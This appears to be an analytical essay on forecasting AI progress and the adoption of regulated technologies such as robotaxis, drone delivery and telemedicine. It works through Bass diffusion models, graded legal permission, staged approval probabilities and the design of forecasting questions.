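The update's forecast, now unanimous, is that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. The update defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone depends on a company's own preference, so no licence, insurer or customer can delay it.

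The change was abrupt. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

The new estimate is also uncertain. It comes from one company, and the 80% is a guess. METR's figure for the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed in each case, AI alone would have produced an acceleration of about 1.1 to 2.5 times. METR concluded that growth in computing power for training could not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the supporting evidence. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests overstate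 how useful AI is for messier work.

The group's earlier forecasts erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised the figure to about 75%. By November they judged the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right because they are based on different measures.

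In their September 2025 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, but conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if this is achieved. METR's estimate counts against their view that self-improvement is far off, though people still direct the research at Anthropic.

Even so, fast research would not guarantee fast adoption elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and courts and hospitals could take much longer to change their rules. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay imagining the years up to 2026 illustrates the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor credit him with striking accuracy about the technology but say he was mostly wrong about its effects on society, which he has acknowledged.

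### What expert panels expect

The most useful forecasts of adoption come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The older survey in the table covered 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and its medians come from Sarma and colleagues. The ride-hailing figure is a Goldman Sachs projection, from *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence*, rather than a survey result.

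| Source | Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 (medians) |
| LEAP | Adults for whom AI provides daily companionship | 15% by 2030 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines able to outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |
| Goldman Sachs | Share of US ride-hailing served by autonomous vehicles | About 8% in 2030 |

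In LEAP's question on working time, reproduced in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, panelists forecast the share of hours that a future edition of a St. Louis Federal Reserve study, or a similar one, will estimate as "assisted by generative AI". The 6.3% reported for May 2026 is on or slightly ahead of the panel's path. To reach 18% by the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year. At that pace it would pass 10% in mid-2028, about five and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

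The panel made these forecasts in 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. The panel has since begun to repeat some early questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), so its views on adoption may also change.

Goldman Sachs expected about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, up from 1,500 when it made the projection. Waymo alone had about 4,500 by November 2026. If its fleet grew 67% a year, it would reach 35,000 by the end of 2030, and it has recently grown faster than that. The projection looks achievable if demand keeps up with the number of cars.

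Readers can misread survey forecasts if they overlook how the question was worded. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap between the researchers' two medians to the time needed for deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, so the gap can't be read as an adoption lag. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected a similar misreading in LEAP's own report, which had presented a result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later judge the "rapid" scenario the best fit.

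Questions about ability are also easier to settle than questions about use. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, asked 277 experts, 58 unusually accurate forecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A proof only has to be correct, whereas a new medical test also needs trials, regulatory approval and someone to pay for it.

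### Whether AI could shorten approval itself

If AI could speed up approval, future lags would be shorter than past ones, even for robotaxis and medicines. How much time AI could save depends on how the approval time is spent.

| Kind of step | Example | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Permit applications, insurers' coverage policies | Drafting, checking, comparing with the rules | Officials' decisions and legal notice periods |
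| Trials on people | Gene therapy trials | Finding volunteers, analysing results | Waiting to see whether the effect lasts |
| Tests of machines | Driverless test miles | Simulation, finding faults | Building the fleet and expanding it safely |
| Construction | Drone launch sites, transplant wards | Design and scheduling | Building, equipping and staffing them |
| Political consent | Whether aircraft or drones must give way | Summarising public comments | Agreement between people with opposing interests |

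Suppose a new treatment needs 12 months of paperwork, 36 months of trials and 12 months of construction, one after another. If AI makes the paperwork ten times faster, the total falls from 60 months to 49.2, a saving of 18%. Even instant paperwork would save only 20%. In general, if paperwork is a share *p* of the total and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times the old one.

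Some permits involve almost nothing but paperwork. Waymo waited 266 days between its two Californian approvals for the 2026 expansion, and paperwork done ten times faster would have cut that to 27 days. But Waymo was soon using only about 1% of the area open to it, so most residents would not have got service any sooner.

Trials on people are the hardest to shorten. A five-year follow-up takes five years however quickly software analyses the results, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse a rapid increase in experiments on people. AI could still save years by choosing better treatments to test. If it raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to one in five, a company would need an average of five attempts for each success instead of ten.

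Machines can be tested faster by testing many at once. Driving 250 million miles would take 500 cars almost seven years at 200 miles a day each, but 5,000 cars could do it in about eight months. But a company would then have to put thousands of cars on the road before it had the evidence that they were safe.

Political consent is the least predictable step. Medicare kept its rural limit on telemedicine for about two decades, then dropped it within weeks when the pandemic arrived. Very capable AI might create similar pressure by making the harm from delay visible, for example if patients in one country could get a treatment that another had not yet approved. It could also provoke resistance, as cultivated meat did in several American states when almost no one there could buy it yet.

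## Mathematical models of graded permission

If the law allows 2% of demand to be met, a forecaster still has to estimate how much of that 2% will be met in five years. Forecasters usually do this with the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast first purchases of household goods. The standard model assumes a market of fixed size, but a small change lets the market grow each time the law permits more.

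### The Bass model

The model is a single equation for the speed at which use grows:

dN/dt = (p + qN/C)(C − N)

*N* is the number of people using the product so far, *dN/dt* is the number who start each year, and *C* is the number who will eventually use it. Each year, a fraction *p + qN/C* of the remaining *C − N* people start. The constant *p* covers people who would start regardless of what others did, perhaps because of an advertisement. The term *qN/C* rises with the share of eventual users who have already started. Marketing researchers call *p* the coefficient of innovation and *q* the coefficient of imitation.

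Commonly quoted averages are about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. With those values, 3% of the market adopts per year at the start. Once half the market has the product, the yearly rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% of the remaining half, which is 11% of the whole market. Growth then slows as non-users run out, so total adoption follows an S-shaped curve.

Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the model and its many descendants. For a product that starts from zero, the share of the market reached after *t* years is

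N/C = (1 − E) / (1 + (q/p)E), where E = e^(−(p+q)t)

and growth is fastest after ln(*q/p*)/(*p + q*) years, which is 6.2 years in this example.

Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, point out that the equation treats everyone in the market as alike and equally connected to everyone else. They also describe another explanation of the S-shape, in which falling prices bring in people with lower and lower incomes and imitation matters little. The equation can fit the data under either explanation, so a good fit is weak evidence that people copied one another.

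### A ceiling that moves

Researchers have long known that the size of the market may change. *Innovation Diffusion in a Dynamic Potential Adopter Population* (Mahajan and Peterson, 1978) lets the market size *C* vary over time and applies the resulting model to two innovations. *Discontinuous Innovation Diffusion Analysis* (Govindarajan and Ramaswamy, 1990) lists government actions, prices and marketing among the things that can change it. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models technologies whose ceilings rise as related technologies develop, so that better chips, for instance, raise the ceiling for AI.

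For graded permission, the ceiling has three parts:

C(t) = g(t) · s(t) · M

*M* is total demand, *g* is the share of it that the law allows companies to serve at time *t*, and *s* is the share of that lawful demand for which someone will pay. Separating *g* from *s* matters most in medicine. Telemedicine before 2020, for example, had a high *g* but a low *s*. Because *s* describes only lawful demand, it is close to 1 if insurers cover nearly all the patients whom the law allows a company to treat, even if they cover only half of all patients.

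### A worked example

Suppose payment is no obstacle (*s* = 1), *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. If the law opens the whole market at once, at year 5 *E* = e^(−2.05) = 0.129, and the share is 0.871/2.631, or 33%. The share reaches 81% at year 10.

Now suppose the law opens 2% of demand until year 3, 10% until year 6, and 40% after that. At each change, the product already has some users, so the calculation needs a version of the formula that starts from an existing share *u₀* of the ceiling. *Some Dynamic Market Models* (2015) derives it:

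N/C = (p + qu₀ − p(1 − u₀)E) / (p + qu₀ + q(1 − u₀)E)

1. In the first three years, use rises from zero to 15% of the ceiling. The ceiling is 2% of total demand, so this is 0.30% of the total.
2. At year 3 the ceiling rises to 10%, and the same 0.30% fills only 3.0% of it. Two years later *E* = e^(−0.82) = 0.440, and the formula gives (0.0414 − 0.0128)/(0.0414 + 0.1623), or 14%. At year 5, then, use is 14% of 10%, or 1.4% of total demand. By year 6 it is 2.2%.
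3. At year 6 the ceiling rises to 40%, of which 2.2% is about one eighteenth. Four years later, use has reached 38% of the ceiling, or 15% of total demand.

| Permission | Use at year 5 | Use at year 10 | Adoption lag to 1% | Adoption lag to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full from the start | 33% | 81% | 0.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2%, then 10%, then 40% | 1.4% | 15% | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |

A forecaster who treated the first permit as full permission would overestimate use by a factor of about 24 at year 5 and a factor of five at year 10. The law still allows 40% of demand at year 10, so most of the gap between use and that ceiling is a delay caused by opening the market late.

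The result also depends on how use starts in newly opened places. The equation treats new and old territory as one market, so existing users in one city help to persuade people in the next. A more cautious modeller could run a separate curve for each newly opened part, starting from zero on the day it opens. *Modeling competition between two pharmaceutical drugs using innovation diffusion models* (Guseo and Mortarino, 2015), a study of two diabetes drugs in Italy, goes to the other extreme with an equation that has an extra term raising sales whenever the ceiling rises. The solution is the ceiling multiplied by the original curve, so if a law raised the ceiling fivefold, use would jump fivefold the same day.

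| Use in newly opened places | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from zero in each | 1.3% | 13% |
| Grows as part of one market | 1.4% | 15% |
| Catches up on the day they open | 3.3% | 33% |

The term comes from a 2009 model by Guseo and Guidolin, in which the ceiling on adoption rises as more people hear about a product. That makes sense where awareness brings in buyers. The model would suit telemedicine in March 2020 fairly well, because doctors and patients already had the equipment. It would be a poor choice for robotaxis, because a company has to put cars in each new city.

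The choice of *p* matters even more. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on a 2007 review of the field, gives average values from 0.0007 to 0.03, so the example's *p* is at the top of the range. With the lowest value and the same *q*, adoption under full permission reaches 1.0% at year 5 and 7.5% at year 10, while adoption under stepwise permission reaches 0.04% and 0.5%.

A forecaster who sees a share of about 1% at year 5 therefore can't tell from that figure alone whether the law is limiting the product or people are slow to try it. The share inside the permitted area can help separate the two. In the stepwise example with the higher *p*, the product has 14% of the demand open to it, compared with 1% under full permission with the lowest *p*. Waymo had an estimated 22% of ride-hailing in its San Francisco area when its national share was tiny, which looks much more like the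 stepwise case.

The equation needs two changes when use can fall. If a regulator cuts the ceiling below current use, the surplus fades over a year or more in the equation, but a ban takes effect at once, so the modeller has to cap *N* at *C* directly. Users may also leave voluntarily, as many telemedicine patients did after 2020. Langrené and colleagues describe a version with an added term, −μ*N*, where μ is the fraction of users who stop each year.

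### Production limits

The Bass equation covers only demand. A model can include supply by capping the equation's yearly growth in use at *K*, the most that companies can add in a year.

Suppose *K* is 1% of total demand. Under full permission, people want to adopt faster than this from the first day, so use grows by one percentage point a year, reaching 5% at year 5 and 10% at year 10. Under stepwise permission, the production limit has no effect until year 6, when the ceiling reaches 40%. Use then rises from 2.2% to 6.2% at year 10. Without the production limit, use at year 10 was 66 percentage points higher under full permission than under stepwise permission, but with the limit, the difference is less than four points. A forecaster who ignores supply will therefore overestimate the effect of a change in the law.

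Customers who can't get a product may also affect those who have not asked for it yet. *Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Restrictions* (Jain, Mahajan and Muller, 1991) presents a model in which people join a waiting list and then receive the product at a limited rate, and fits it to telephones in Israel, where applications had exceeded installations since 1949. The average wait was 3.7 years, and a longer list seemed to discourage new applicants. Telephone shortages were once common. Islam and Fiebig (2001) cite official waiting lists of about 50 million people worldwide, with an average wait of two years.

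*Managing demand and sales dynamics in new product diffusion under supply constraint*, by Ho, Savin and Terwiesch, also extends the Bass model. It allows waiting customers to give up, and those who do don't recommend the product to anyone. Growth could then be slower than supply would allow.

### A test on fast growth

Waymo's growth since 2024 can be used to test the model after takeoff. Here *p* stays at 0.03 and *q* at 0.38, and *C* is set so that the curve passes through 50,000 weekly rides in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. The table compares the resulting forecasts with later figures and with two alternatives fitted to the same two points, a Bass curve with *q* = 1 and plain exponential growth.

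| | Bass, q = 0.38 | Bass, q = 1 | Exponential | Reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted ceiling, rides a week | 5.6 million | 3.1 million | None | Unknown |
| March 2026 | 520,000 | 660,000 | 1.25 million | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | 760,000 | 1.1 million | 4 million | 550,000–700,000 |

The Bass forecast with ordinary parameter values did well 11 months ahead and was somewhat too high after 19 months. Exponential growth was much too high at both dates. But the good result depends heavily on the choice of *q*, since the curve with *q* = 1 passes through the same two points and gives a forecast 45% higher for November. The fitted ceilings also don't correspond to legal limits, because Waymo was entering new cities throughout the period and used only about 1% of the area open to it in California. The test covers only one company and was done with hindsight.

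*Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021) fitted Bass curves to worldwide sales of smartphones, another product that grew very fast. It compared a fixed market with three kinds of growing market. The growing-market curves fitted only slightly better overall, but the improvement was statistically significant.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to early data on household solar panels and used it to forecast adoption in later quarters. The curve's average error was 47%, compared with 16% for a detailed model of how households weigh costs and benefits over time. The paper attributes the curve's larger error to the early data, which had not yet formed an S-shape.

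### Why sales data can't reveal the ceiling early

In the Waymo test, ceilings of 3.1 million and 5.6 million rides fitted the same early data, and diffusion models generally have this problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, observed that the fitted ceiling is often close to the latest number of users, which would imply that growth was about to stop. When they re-estimated the model for 12 innovations as more data came in, a 10% rise in the observed number of users raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the estimate of *q* by about 10%. In realistic simulations, the standard method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate *q* by 30%.

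These errors explain how a formal model can lead a forecaster to predict that slow growth will stay slow. The fitted curve levels off just above the last data point, and the forecaster mistakes this plateau for a finding.

Better statistics can't fully solve the problem. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proved that if a product will end with *N* users, no unbiased method can reliably estimate *N* from early sales until roughly *N*^(2/3) people have adopted. For a product that will reach a million users, that is on the order of 10,000. When a product spreads almost entirely by imitation, two thirds of the time to peak growth has passed before those 10,000 have adopted. Data on Amazon products showed the same pattern. The limit is less severe when many people adopt independently, as they do with *p* = 0.03.

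Baek and colleagues also found that the other quantities, including the strength of imitation, are much easier to learn. Outside information about market size can therefore make an early forecast usable. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, likewise advise setting market size from another source, such as a survey of buyers' intentions, and using sales data only for *p* and *q*. Before sales data exist, a forecaster can use values from similar products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, related the values in 213 applications to the type of innovation and the country, and showed how to combine them with new data. Lilien and colleagues warn that such collections consist mostly of successes, so the forecaster must also allow for the chance that the product fails.

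For a product that needs permission, the law is an obvious outside source for an upper limit on the number of lawful users. The actual number will be lower because some people who could lawfully use the product won't want it, but the limit comes from a published document, so it doesn't change with the latest sales figures.

### Estimating the open share from a legal text

There seems to be no standard method for turning a permit into a value of *g*. The closest attempt, *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026), represents legal coverage of AI as a smooth curve from 0 to 1, with 10% coverage on the date the EU's AI Act entered into force and 90% two years later. These values are assumptions, and they describe how much regulation is in place, not how much use it allows. Permits also usually change *g* in jumps rather than smoothly.

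A more direct method is to extend the calculation for the night-time taxi company to every clause that excludes some demand. Consider an invented permit for drone delivery in one American county, measured against the country's 60 million parcels a day:

| Clause | Share of remaining demand | Running value of g |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries within the county only | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Packages of up to five pounds | 80% | 0.40% |
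| Daylight only | 90% | 0.36% |
| No flights near the airport | 75% | 0.27% |
| At most 500 flights a day | 500 of the remaining 162,000 parcels | 0.0008% |

The last clause matters most, though a news report might well leave it out. A limit on volume overrides the percentages above it whenever it allows fewer deliveries than they do. A cap on vehicles has to be converted into trips before this comparison. For example, Zoox's federal exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year. At Waymo's early 2026 rate of 24 rides per car per day, 2,500 vehicles would provide about 420,000 rides a week, or 0.7% to 0.9% of American ride-hailing.

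Each percentage has to be a share of what is left after the earlier clauses. If most homes near the airport receive heavy goods that the weight limit already excludes, the airport clause removes a smaller share of the remaining deliveries than its share of the map.

Some provisions don't reduce *g*. A rule requiring a separate pilot for each drone leaves the same parcels open but makes delivery expensive, so it belongs in *s* or in the production limit. Other provisions are hard to measure, such as California's test of "unreasonable risk". For these, a forecaster can ask two people to score the text separately and use the difference between their scores as a rough range.

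A permit adds nothing to *g* until every necessary agency has approved. In California, for example, Waymo waited nine months between approvals. If a permission is temporary, *g* should fall again on the day it expires unless renewal is likely, so the forecaster also needs to estimate the probability of renewal.

### Stages with a chance of delay or withdrawal

In the worked example, the law permits more on known dates, but real regulators don't commit so far ahead. A model can instead treat permission as a series of stages, each with a yearly chance of advance, delay or withdrawal.

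Suppose a company needs three more approvals to reach a general rule. Each year, it has a 30% chance of getting the next approval, a 60% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of losing permission for good. An approval is three times as likely as a loss, so the company has a 75% chance of eventually passing each stage it reaches. Its chance of passing all three is 0.75³, or 42%, but only 13% within five years and 35% within ten. Delay therefore lowers a five-year forecast far more than the long-run chance. Some permissions return after a lapse, as Medicare's telemedicine payments did twice, and a modeller can add a route back to allow for this.

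Stages and the Bass curve work together. Return to the worked example at year 6, when the ceiling is due to rise from 10% to 40%, and give each possible outcome an invented probability:

| At year 6 | Probability | Use at year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling rises to 40% on time | 40% | 15.1% |
| It rises two years late | 30% | 10.6% |
| It stays at 10% | 20% | 6.4% |
| The regulator withdraws permission | 10% | 0% |

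The average is 10.5%, well below the 15% implied by the official timetable. In the table, the chance of passing 10% by year 10 is 70%, although the delay case passes it only narrowly. In a forecast of whether a threshold will be passed, the spread of outcomes matters as much as the average.

### The objection to multiplying stages

Critics argue that stage models make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how a forecaster lists many things that must happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities into a tiny number. Its standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. Silver reached that figure by listing six hurdles and giving Trump about a 50% chance of clearing each.

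Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove that the 2% forecast was wrong. Better evidence is that after he had passed four hurdles, the method still implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, when prediction markets put his chance of nomination at about 74%. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* reports an analysis by Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam, who traced the error to treating the stages as independent. A candidate who survives four hurdles is probably strong, and so more likely to survive the fifth.

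The reply is that multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages went well:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a technology must pass four stages. Half of new technologies are strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and half are weak, with a 30% chance. Nobody can tell them apart at first, so an average technology has a 60% chance of passing the first stage. Those that pass are more likely to be strong, so the chance rises to 75% at the second stage, 84% at the third and 88% at the fourth. Multiplying these four figures gives a 33% chance of passing every stage. Using 60% for all four stages gives 13%, which is too low.

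Conditional probabilities correct for dependence but leave two other sources of bias. Forecasters hesitate to give a stage 97% even when they should, and ten stages at 80% multiply to only 11%. They also list stages that a company can avoid. Zipline, for example, began in Rwanda instead of waiting for American permission. A forecaster can guard against both biases by using few stages, asking whether a company could bypass each one, and comparing the final probability with the share of similar technologies that reached large-scale use. If a stage model gives 2% and the reference class gives 20%, the stages need to be rechecked.

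Dismissing stage models altogether is the opposite mistake, because an outcome that really does need several separate approvals can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

### How far one permission should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new technology has a 5% chance of reaching 1% of its market within ten years, and a regulator then grants it first permission. Suppose also that 90% of technologies that reach that share in time have first permission by this point, compared with 30% of those that don't reach it.

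Out of 1,000 such technologies, 50 will scale, and 45 of them have permission. Of the 950 that won't scale, 285 have permission. The chance that a technology with permission will scale is therefore 45 out of 330, or about 14%. This is nearly three times the original 5%, but the technology is still much more likely not to scale. If permission had not arrived by then, the chance would have dropped to 0.7%.

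The size of the change depends on how often technologies that go nowhere get the same permission. The percentages in this table are also invented:

| New information | Seen in those that scale | Seen in those that don't | Chance rises from 5% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permit for supervised tests | 95% | 80% | 6% |
| First permission, as above | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| A general rule, with payment | 70% | 5% | 42% |

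A test permit barely changes the forecast, because most failures get one too. A general rule that allows payment is less common among successes than a test permit, but it is much stronger evidence of success because hardly any failures get one.

Successive permits, like successive stages, have to be assessed conditionally on the earlier ones. If a second permit tripled the odds again, the chance of success would rise from 14% to 32%. But a company that has one permit usually gets the next. If, among companies with a first permit, 95% of those that eventually succeed and 70% of those that fail get a second, the second permit raises the chance only to 18%.

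A researcher who wanted to replace the invented percentages with real ones would have to count permitted technologies that stalled as well as those that spread, and follow the unfinished cases for long enough. They would also have to count each kind of permit separately, because an average across test licences and general rules would not describe either accurately.

### Forecast questions about volume

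Many forecasting questions are about whether something will be legal or available by a certain date. The answer can be yes even if almost nobody uses it, a problem that questions about volume of use avoid.

| Question about permission | How it can mislead | Question about volume |
|---|---|---|
| Will the FAA allow routine drone delivery beyond the pilot's sight by the end of 2028? | A rule could take effect with few deliveries under it | Will drones make an average of at least 100,000 paid deliveries a day in the United States in the last quarter of 2028? |
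| Will robotaxis operate in 30 American cities by the end of 2028? | A city with a dozen cars counts as much as San Francisco | Will cars with nobody in the driver's seat give at least 5% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2028? |
| Will five states let AI renew prescriptions by the end of 2028? | Pilots in which a doctor approves every renewal would count | In 2028, what share of American prescription renewals will AI issue without a doctor reviewing each one? |

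A good question about volume should specify the count, the denominator, and the period. The period should be a recent quarter or year, because a running total such as Walmart's two million drone deliveries can only rise and is a poor measure of the current pace. The question should also specify how much human supervision is allowed before something no longer counts as use of the technology. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether to count Tesla's Bay Area service, which has an employee in the driver's seat.

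A forecasting question about Waymo's weekly rides needs a backup source. Waymo has given less precise figures since the spring of 2026, so a question that relied on the company's announcements might have no clear answer. The backup could be California's quarterly filings, with a stated method for scaling them up to the whole country.

Asking about several thresholds, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, shows whether a forecaster expects a small service, steady growth or takeoff. A single question about 10% would get nearly the same answer from someone who expects 0.2% and someone who expects 6%.

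Questions about permission are still useful when combined with these. A forecaster might give drones a 30% chance of reaching 100,000 deliveries a day if the general rule takes effect by the end of 2027, and 10% if it doesn't. With an 80% chance of the rule taking effect by then, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. The chance is higher with the rule partly because of the rule's own effect, and partly because regulators are more likely to finish a rule when companies are ready to use it.
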